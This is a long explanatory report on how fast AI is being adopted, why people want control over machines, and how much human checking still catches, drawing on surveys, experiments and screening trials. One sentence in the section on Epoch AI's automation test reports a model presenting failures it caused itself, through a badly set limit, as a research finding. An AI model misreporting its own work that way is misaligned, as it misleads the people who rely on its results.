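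Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies depends on where people use it. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compared technologies by the number of years since their first mass-market product. It found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, and faster than either the computer or the internet when use at home was included. The August 2025 update shows the same pattern. According to Quality Digest, overall use was far ahead of both earlier technologies at the same stage, but use at work had risen only from 33.3% to 37.4% over the previous year, while use outside work had risen from 36% to 48.7%. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* still describes the overall pace as similar to that of personal computers in the 1980s.

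The comparison favours AI in one respect, because a personal computer in the 1980s was a major purchase, whereas anyone with a computer or phone can try a chatbot for free. An early computer owner had therefore spent more on the technology than someone who typed a question into a chatbot last month.

### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the disagreement between adoption estimates arises because some surveys count firms and others count workers. If an economy has 90 firms with five employees each and ten with 500 each, and only the large firms use AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 92% of workers. Most firms are small, so a large share of workers can work for firms that use AI even when the share of firms using it is low.

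Survey wording also affects reported adoption. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI "in any of its business functions", having previously asked only about use in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. Part of any rise in reported adoption across that date is therefore due to the new wording.

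*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) points out that surveys of workers show higher AI adoption in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms show the reverse. One possible reason is that managers who answer for their firms don't know what employees do with their own chatbot accounts. The surveys also disagree about whether use is rising. In the Stanford summary, one series shows that use at work has fallen, while Gallup's series and that of Bick and colleagues have both risen towards 50%.

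McKinsey's 37% is the share of companies reporting an effect from AI, not the share using it. It has stayed flat while use has grown, which suggests that many companies have adopted AI without changing much else. But it would also stay flat if the companies already reporting an effect earned twice as much from AI as the year before, because it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### Will AI spread slowly?

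The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, much as electricity did. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and the still slower work of fitting them into organisations. Where errors are dangerous, they expect the demand for safety to slow adoption further. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors too many false alarms.

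In 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A comparison with the adoption of the personal computer therefore has to include how much people use each technology, as well as how many people use it.

The opposing case rests on the same surveys, plus the price and form of the technology. A firm can use a chatbot without buying new equipment. Falling prices give the buyer of a machine a reason to wait, but a firm that pays for AI by the task can start now and switch to a cheaper model next year. If the firm has to rebuild its procedures around one system, however, it too has a reason to wait.

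*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On one science exam, the cost of a 75% score fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents under 18 months later. Costs fall fastest just after a system first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about fivefold a year two years later.

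Buyers may not have noticed most of this fall in prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled over 21,000 posted prices and found that prices adjusted for model quality roughly halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models work through problems at greater length, using more tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. Both findings can be right if the cheapest way to reach an old standard keeps getting cheaper while buyers move on to models that do more work per task. Zhu's estimate is also fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changed it by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a total yearly fall of 0.73.

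Even a 13-fold fall in the price of AI saves little if AI is a small part of a task's cost. Suppose a task costs 30 cents in AI fees and $5 for a person to check the result. After the price falls, the total drops from $5.30 to about $5.02, a saving of 5%. If the firm could also do without the check, the task would cost about two cents. Cheaper AI therefore speeds up adoption far more where nobody has to check each result.

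### From benchmarks to usable work

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. It concluded that even high scores would not imply that AI could automate whole digital professions, because the benchmark tasks were too well defined and self-contained.

Epoch AI ran a harder test by giving AI models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grading the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was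 studying.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November and found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. So benchmark scores can be a poor guide to which of two models will be more useful.

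A score of 82% may also be further from usable work than it looks. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all ten in only 14% of attempts. At 99%, it would meet all ten in 90%. Real requirements are not independent, but this example shows how steady improvement in quality could produce a sudden jump in the number of tasks a firm can hand over to AI.

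The test is limited evidence of slow diffusion because it covers one research organisation and excludes work that AI already does well. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The top score also rose by 17 points in about three weeks, if the two rounds are comparable.

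Workers are less demanding, or choose easier tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a July survey of 1,106 employed Americans, who said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. But AI rarely did most of a task. It did so most often in software design, and even there only 10% of workers handed over all or nearly all of the work. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

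So far the evidence supports the critics' view that people start using AI quickly, and also Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations change slowly around it. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) adds some support for the organisational explanation. It reports that adoption in Europe and the United States is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI. This is a correlation, and well-managed firms may differ in other ways.

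There is less evidence that safety demands are slowing AI adoption. Epoch AI's staff rejected the models' work because it was not good enough, and better models could remove that obstacle within months. If safety demands determine how fast AI spreads, adoption should lag in dangerous work even after AI does that work well. Industry averages are too coarse to test this, since one hospital may use AI for both billing and diagnosis.

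### Adoption without a record of supervision

These figures don't measure whether anyone supervises the AI. The Census survey counts a firm as a user whether its clerks approve every reply that an AI system drafts to customers or the system sends replies by itself. Epoch AI's question about editing comes closer to measuring supervision, but a worker who changed nothing may have read all of the output or none of it.

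Surveys of workers could record the withdrawal of supervision as a fall in adoption. Suppose twenty clerks each approve an AI system's replies, and their employer then lets the system send them unchecked and keeps one clerk to handle complaints. The system writes as many replies as before, and the Census Bureau still counts one firm that uses AI. But a survey of workers would count one user instead of twenty, or none if the remaining clerk doesn't use AI.

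## Experiments and surveys: the wish for control and what people then do

People may hold back from using a machine because it is poor value or because they dislike giving up control. Experiments can separate these reasons in a way that adoption figures cannot, though they are better at identifying a cause than at measuring how long it lasts.

### Control that changes nothing

People sometimes behave as if they could influence pure chance. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined this illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the real odds justify. In the best-known experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for $1. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, report that 27 people chose their own ticket and 26 received one from the experimenter. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to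 buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96.

In another of Langer's experiments, some participants learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. The experimenter then offered to swap their tickets for ones in a lottery with plainly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

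A high asking price is weak evidence of an illusion, however. The tickets carried pictures of football players, so people may have chosen a player they liked. They may also have dreaded selling a ticket that went on to win. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 paper that describes four unsuccessful attempts to replicate Langer's work and a related study.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and published their plans in advance. In one, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. Those who chose gave an average rating of 5.49, and those who did not gave 5.45. In another, participants could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents on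 average.

In some later experiments, a minority of people did think the box they had chosen was more likely to contain a prize, but they had believed this before they chose it. Suppose three tickets are equally likely to win, and one person in five thinks the middle one is lucky. If people choose their own tickets, 20% end up with one they believe is lucky, compared with about 7% if the experimenter hands out tickets at random. The choosers are therefore more confident on average, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs.

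Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing does little by itself to create an illusion of control. But they argue that people who buy real lottery tickets already believe they can influence the outcome, for instance by picking family birthdays. The illusion may therefore exist even if choosing does not cause it.

A control that does nothing can also reduce fear. Clark and Wohl describe a study of patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can provoke intense anxiety. Patients panicked less if they had a dial that they believed would lower the carbon dioxide, although the dial had no effect. This result is more relevant to nervous passengers, including those who rode the early automatic lifts, than the lottery experiments are, but the study involved patients under unusual stress and covered only a short period.

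Some slot machine manufacturers once made commercial use of perceived control by adding a "stopper" button that let gamblers brake the reels. The machine had already determined the outcome when the reels began to spin, but according to Clark and Wohl, many gamblers who won after pressing the button felt strongly that they had caused the win.

### How people react when an algorithm errs

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it with 2,367 participants. In the main version, participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. The algorithm was a statistical model built from the records of past students.

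Some participants saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, some made 15 forecasts themselves and learned how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The bonus was $1 for each forecast, out of ten, that came within five percentiles of the truth.

In the first experiment, the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts, but those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five experiments, people who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it do better. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People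 who made errors themselves did not lose significantly more confidence in their own forecasts.

Participants in the admissions task could be excused for not noticing that the model was better. Its average error was about 23 percentiles and theirs was about 27, a difference that is easy to miss in 15 forecasts. That excuse is less convincing for a second task, in which people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform put people off there too. Among those who saw the model do better, the effect was statistically significant in the larger of the two airline experiments but not in the smaller.

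Participants who had not seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. The aversion was therefore a reaction to the model's errors rather than an initial dislike of machines. This complicates the theory that adoption spreads by contact, because a user who has watched a machine fail may discourage others, even if the machine fails less often than people do.

### A small adjustment makes a large difference

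Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 participants predicted the percentile ranks of high-school students on a mathematics test. They knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could use the model only by accepting its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

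A later experiment with 816 participants varied the size of the permitted adjustment, as Dietvorst and colleagues report.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

The differences among the last three rows are too small to be statistically significant. People wanted some influence but were almost indifferent to how much they had. They also used less influence than they were allowed. Those who could move a forecast by up to two percentiles moved it by 1.33 on average, and those who could move it by up to ten moved it by five.

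Letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly can reduce the average error even if their changes make those forecasts worse, because more people then use the model. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 25 percentiles and the model's by 17.5. If 47% use the model unchanged and the rest rely on their own forecasts, the average error is about 21.5. If 68% use it and each of them makes its forecasts worse by the full two percentiles allowed, the average error is about 21.3.

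The kind of control people have over a model affects their accuracy more than their willingness to use it. In an experiment with 1,040 participants, 77% chose the model when they could overrule ten of its twenty forecasts by any amount, about the same share as when they could adjust every forecast slightly. But those who could overrule it performed no better than people who could not change its forecasts at all. They made larger changes than people limited to slight adjustments, and some of those who rejected the model made particularly poor forecasts.

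In a further experiment with 818 participants, those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied, tolerated its errors better and were more willing to use it again.

A two-percentile adjustment gives people little control, but that control is real, and the experimenters described it truthfully. Users may feel cheated, by contrast, if they find out that a button is connected to nothing. It is unclear why the adjustment works. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want a share in producing the result. If so, a stop button in a driverless car may satisfy passengers less than a choice of route, because the button does nothing on a normal trip. The button should matter more if passengers mainly want protection. An experiment that gave some passengers the button and others the choice of route could distinguish between these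 explanations.

### What people pay to rely on themselves

Economists have measured how much money people will give up to keep control. In an experiment reported in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants estimated how likely they were to answer one quiz question correctly and how likely an anonymous partner was to answer a different one. They then chose which of the two answers to bet on. Based on their estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time.

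The estimates matter because people tend to overrate their own abilities. Some may bet on themselves because they think they are more likely than their partner to succeed. But overconfidence doesn't explain why a person who gives themselves a 50% chance and their partner 55% would still bet on themselves. With a $20 prize, that person knowingly gives up $1 in expected winnings.

Owens and colleagues set out the calculation in a 2012 working paper, in which the gap was smaller, at 59.9% against 56.3%. Let p_s be a participant's estimate of their own chance and p_m their estimate of the partner's. Someone with a consistent taste for control bets on themselves whenever

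p_s − p_m > k,

where k is a personal cutoff. A cutoff of zero means that control is worth nothing to them, and a negative one means that they will accept worse odds to keep it. The average was −0.06 by one method of estimation and −0.03 by a more cautious one. Multiplied by $20, these are worth $1.19 and $0.62, or about 15% and 8% of average expected winnings of $8.04. The published paper gives the same range.

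Most participants were not willing to pay for control. By the cautious method, 45 of the 69 with consistent choices had a cutoff of zero, 18 gave up an average of $3.02 for control, and six paid to avoid it. Freundt and Herz also found that people in a large online sample differed widely. Participants almost always took the better odds when the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points.

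Participants may also choose control less often when they can see what they lose by it. In one version of the 2012 experiment, 22 people chose without making any estimates, and they bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, compared with 59.9% for those who saw their estimates on the screen. With so few people in the first group, the difference could be due to chance. If it holds more widely, publishing a machine's safety record beside a human's could weaken the demand for control.

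In 2014 the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured the value of control differently. Their participants first revealed the terms on which they would be equally happy to keep a decision or delegate it to another person. Later they priced the gamble that each option amounted to, without having to make the decision. They valued the delegated gamble more highly, so they had been giving up money to keep the decision. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment, confirmed the result for individuals and found that teams valued control about as much.

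People may want control because they like power, dislike interference or prefer to rely on themselves. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) compared these motives in France and Japan and found that only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country.

In all of these experiments, the alternative to deciding for oneself was to let another person decide, not a machine. The premium is therefore what people pay to rely on themselves, whoever or whatever would otherwise take over. People give up self-reliance when they replace their own car with one that drives itself, but not when a machine replaces their taxi driver, because they had already left the driving to someone else. If self-reliance is the main motive, the wish for control should delay self-driving private cars more than driverless taxis.

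### Three wishes that surveys tend to combine

People who say that humans should stay in control may want to act for themselves, want some human to be able to act, or want someone to hold responsible. Employers can meet these wishes in different ways, only some of which keep a supervisor employed.

| Wish | What might satisfy it | Is a supervisor needed? |
|---|---|---|
| To act oneself | A final say, a small adjustment or a stop button | No |
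| To have some human able to act | An attendant, a driver or remote staff | Yes, though one may watch many machines |
| To have someone to hold responsible | An owner, manufacturer or insurer that must answer for harm | Not necessarily |

One of Dietvorst's 2015 experiments helps separate the first two wishes. Its 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so they had no influence over the result either way. Seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it, which a wish to act oneself cannot explain. But they chose the model more often than people choosing between the model's forecasts and their own, which suggests that both wishes were at work. This comparison is inexact because it is between separate experiments.

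Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, varied whether participants kept control independently of whether they dealt with a human or a machine. In each of three experiments, about 210 people compared a human expert with an algorithm. Each option either left the final decision to the participant or made it for them, and each had either worse or better expected results, such as a return of 3% or 21% in the investment experiments.

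The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each factor explained. Each range covers the separate effects for the expert and the algorithm.

| Decision | Better results | Having the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 20–26% | 1–2% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 21–25% | No detectable effect |
| Imagined dating service | 8–10% | 13–15% |

People investing money mostly chose the option with the better return, regardless of who made the decision. In the dating experiment, control mattered more than the accuracy of the match. Schaap and colleagues had expected dating to differ from investing, because a good match is harder to define than a profit and a poor match can feel more personal.

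The dating results also show that people wanted the final say. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). When both options gave them the same amount of control, the average was about 3.1, a slight preference for the human. When only the algorithm left them the final say, the average rose to 5.55.

None of the options in these experiments was an algorithm with a human expert watching over it, so they don't measure how much a customer would value a supervisor in addition to having the final say. The dating choices were also imaginary. Control mattered slightly in the imagined investment and not detectably in the real one, and its effect might also weaken with real dates.

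The wish for someone to hold responsible is harder to study. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for taking advice from an algorithm than from another human. A doctor who expects such judgements has a reason to involve a colleague even if the colleague adds nothing to the diagnosis. But decision-makers may prefer to avoid responsibility. Owens and colleagues point to studies in which people used an intermediary to shift the blame for a harmful choice. So customers may want a human to answer for a decision that nobody in the company wants to take responsibility for.

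### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from humans. They note that people already let software suggest routes, films and romantic partners. Yet some companies that sell algorithmic advice go to great lengths to present it as the work of humans, which suggests they expect customers to want a person involved. Customers who believe this think they are getting human judgement, but the company doesn't have to pay for it.

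This finding is compatible with algorithm aversion, because the strongest evidence of aversion comes from people who have watched an algorithm make mistakes. People who receive advice also keep the final decision, as a driver does when using a navigation app, whereas a passenger in a driverless car cannot simply take the wheel. That people like algorithmic advice is therefore only weak evidence that they will accept automation they cannot control.

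MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis in which Jackson Lu and colleagues combined the results of 163 studies comparing people's preferences for AI and for humans. People preferred AI only when they both thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the ratings given to AI fall below the average rating given to a human.

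Public transport fits the conditions under which people prefer a machine fairly well. A metro train needs to stop at the right place but does not need to understand its passengers. The meta-analysis also found that people reacted more favourably to physical robots than to algorithms they could not see. Medicine is a harder case, because patients may think their circumstances are unusual even when a standard treatment would suit them. An average across tasks does not show how any one group of customers will react. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) also treats the wish for agency as only one of several mechanisms behind the aversion.

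The reluctance to accept AI may also be fading. Li's *From Tools to Agents*, another meta-analysis, found that it is only small and has been decreasing. People might be getting used to AI, or the systems that researchers ask about might be getting better. Better systems would be enough to explain the decrease under Lu's theory, which predicts that people accept a machine more readily once they consider it more capable.

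### What people say and what they do

Surveys regularly find that control is one of the public's main worries about automated decisions. Schaap and colleagues cite several, including work by the Pew Research Center, but their own participants gave control no detectable weight when investing real money. The experiment shows that a worry people readily express may have little influence on a particular choice, though with only £1 to invest, it cannot show what people would do with their savings.

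Other studies also find a gap between what people say and what they do. Schaap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu in which people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used it. People are not always more willing to use machines than they say they are. Lu's meta-analysis found more favourable reactions to AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour.

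The wording of a question can contribute to the gap. A survey might ask about adoption ("Would you ride in a driverless car?") or about supervision ("Should a human always be able to take over?"). Someone can answer yes to both and see no contradiction, particularly if they assume that remote staff can take over. To predict which supervisors will remain, a survey would have to specify who could intervene, how quickly and at what extra cost to the customer.

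Surveys of people who already know a technology have a further problem. The driverless-car company Waymo reports in *Examples of Automation That Raised Eyebrows Before Becoming Mainstream* on more than 200 Phoenix residents who described themselves as well informed about self-driving technology. Nearly three in four supported self-driving cars on local roads, and Waymo takes this as evidence that people embrace a technology more as they understand it better.

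The same result could appear even if information had never changed anybody's mind, because supporters may read more about a subject they like. Suppose 40% of a city's residents support driverless cars and the rest oppose them. If 45% of supporters but only 10% of opponents describe themselves as well informed, supporters who say this make up 18% of the city and opponents who say it make up 6%. Three-quarters of the people who call themselves well informed would then support the cars. A larger sample would not help, because it would contain the same imbalance.

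Comparisons of riders with non-riders have the same weakness, since people who fear the cars are less likely to try them. A better method is to survey the same residents before and after a service opens, and to do the same in a similar city without one. If support rises from 35% to 50% in the first city and from 35% to 45% in the second, the service accounts for about five percentage points of the fifteen-point rise. The other ten probably came from national news, advertising or other influences that both cities shared.

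Even a genuine change in attitude may not last. Passengers who enjoy the novelty of an empty driver's seat on their first trip may lose interest once it becomes ordinary, and fear can fade for the same reason. Surveys of regular users after a year would therefore be more informative than interviews with people who have just taken their first ride.

Many professionals also resist using algorithms, although they have less reason than students in a laboratory to treat them as a novelty. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom either did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. In another survey, of 240 firms, those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors. Those firms may also be better managed in other respects, so the algorithms may not account for all of the difference.

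### How long the wish for control could delay a machine

The control premium can give a rough idea of the delay. Suppose someone would switch to a machine once it cost no more than the old method if control were worth nothing to them. If they value control at a share π of that cost, they wait until the machine is cheaper by that share. When the machine's cost falls by a share g each year, the extra wait is

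T = ln(1 − π) / ln(1 − g).

The table applies this to the average premium of 8% to 15% in the quiz experiment.

| Yearly fall in the machine's cost | Extra wait at 8% | Extra wait at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 5% | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 2% | 4.1 years | 8.0 years |

People with an average wish for control therefore delay adopting a rapidly improving machine by months, and a barely improving one by years. That wish could not explain a delay of several decades unless costs fell extremely slowly. Some people would wait much longer. Those who paid for control in the 2012 experiment gave up $3.02, or nearly 38% of average expected winnings. Someone willing to give up that share would wait about nine years if costs fell by 5% a year.

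The calculation is only an illustration, because it takes a premium for relying on oneself in a quiz and applies it to machines. It also leaves out people who are too afraid to use a machine at any price, for whom reassurance may matter more than a lower price. The dating experiment suggests that the premium may be larger in personal matters, where people find it harder to agree on what counts as a good result.

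Giving people a token control could remove part of the delay in adopting automation, with little downside. This is most likely to be enough when people mainly want some influence over the result and the machine is safe without their help, as in the forecasting experiments. A hospital patient who worries that an algorithm has overlooked something needs a clinician who can change the decision, because a token control would ease the worry without reducing the risk of an error.

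Customers' willingness to pay also affects which kind of supervisor an operator can afford. If a taxi makes two $20 trips an hour, a supervisor on board who costs $30 an hour adds $15 to each trip, while passengers who value human control at 8% to 15% of the fare would pay only $1.60 to $3. If the same supervisor watched twenty taxis from a desk, the cost would be 75 cents a trip. Passengers' willingness to pay could then be enough on its own to fund a remote supervisor, but not one in each car. This assumes that passengers value a distant human as much as one beside them, which the experiments on control have not tested.

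### When customers would rather have no human

Some customers would pay to avoid human involvement. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (2025) found in five studies that people were less averse to algorithms when deciding with someone else than when deciding alone, because they wanted neutrality. They were more likely to use an algorithm when the two partners had different goals. For example, two friends who disagree about a restaurant may both accept an app's suggestion because they see it as neutral, whereas a human adviser might favour one of them, or seem to.

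Privacy could have the same effect in transport. A passenger may want to make a phone call without being overheard, or may feel uneasy alone with a driver they don't know. Others feel safer with an attendant, as some lift passengers did when they worried about who else might get in. An operator could offer service both with and without a supervisor if enough people wanted each.

Comparing fares might show which preference is stronger, but only if the rides are otherwise alike. If a driverless trip costs $23 and a trip with a driver costs $20, passengers may be paying the extra $3 for privacy, a newer car or novelty. Average fares can also differ because one service makes longer trips or runs at busier times, so a fair comparison would use the same route at the same minute and include tips and waiting times. The cleanest test would offer the same automated car with and without an attendant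 and record which one repeat customers chose.

The fare an operator can charge for driverless cars also depends on the size of its fleet. If only 5% of a city's passengers would pay extra for a car without a driver, they may still be enough to fill a small fleet. The operator could then charge more than its rivals, even though most people would rather have a driver. As the fleet grew, it would need to attract less keen passengers, and the extra fare would shrink or disappear.

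## Trials and usage logs: how much a human check still catches

Customers may pay for a supervisor who catches nothing, but an employer who keeps one to prevent errors needs to know what share of errors the supervisor catches. This is hard to measure because an error that everybody misses isn't logged. The best evidence comes from experimenters who planted errors and from medical researchers who removed a human checker at random and waited for missed cases to surface. Software companies have far more data on people approving a machine's actions, but they can rarely tell from their logs which approvals were mistakes.

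### The ironies of automation

Designers who automate a plant usually leave its operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that both jobs get harder as the automation improves.

Taking over is harder because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time only monitoring, an experienced operator may be a novice again. Operators who ran plants by hand also used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over after a sudden fault has no time to do this, and dealing with the fault probably takes more skill than normal running did.

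Watching is harder because so little happens. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the owner installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because he has no good standard for judging those decisions.

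The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She preferred automatic shutdown to relying on a person where the machine can be stopped simply and cheaply, which is true of a lift but not of an aircraft in flight.

### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and from industrial practice. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. In the experiment, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They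 were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

Each person flew four half-hour sessions. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it had missed.

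The experiment suggests that a predictable machine may dull attention even when it isn't very good, since some of the people with a constant routine had one that missed many malfunctions. This differs slightly from the usual summary of the research, which is that people monitor less well when failures are rarer. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Giving a bored supervisor other work may therefore lower the detection rate. However, the sessions lasted only half an hour, so they could not show whether people with no other task would stay attentive for a whole shift.

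A falling detection rate also means that a check stops being worthwhile sooner under the break-even rule. Suppose a machine's errors drop from one in 100 actions to one in 1,000, and the supervisor's detection rate drops from 60% to 30% because errors are rarer. The check then prevents a twentieth of the losses it used to prevent, rather than the tenth it would have prevented at the old detection rate.

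### Removing one of two radiologists

Breast cancer screening offers a stronger test, because a Swedish trial randomly chose which women's mammograms could be read by one radiologist instead of two. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and gave half of them this standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

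*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January. The table also includes detection figures from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
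| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If that reduction came entirely from replacing two readings with one, about 88% of the women in the AI group had only one radiologist read their scans.

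Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. They are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%. Their estimate ranged from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the method narrowly passed.

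The gain in sensitivity looks larger than it probably is. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, yet only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 surfaced in the following two years. The remaining 1.2 would presumably have surfaced later or never. Early detection may save lives when a cancer would have surfaced later, but it leads to unnecessary treatment when the cancer would never have surfaced. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. If the extra cancers are counted only when they would have surfaced within two years, sensitivity with AI is about 77%.

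MASAI also tested two changes together. The women in the AI group lost a second reader, but their remaining reader gained an AI system that marked suspicious areas. The results show that one radiologist with this system does at least as well as two without it. To learn what a second radiologist would still catch alongside the AI, researchers would need a third group in which every mammogram got the AI and two readers. Many Swedish regions have already started using the method, according to Lund University.

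### Scans that no radiologist reads

In MASAI a radiologist still looked at every image, but a Spanish trial let the AI clear low-risk mammograms by itself while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports the results for 31,301 women, published in March 2026. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer.

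The trial compared both methods on the same women, according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer. This paired design makes the comparison of detection precise. But women would be treated if either method found their cancer, so the trial could not follow what happens to women whom the AI clears and nobody else checks.

Some patients already get a result that no specialist has reviewed. Sánchez describes an autonomous system that checks people with diabetes for eye damage. In a trial of 900 people, it found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration.

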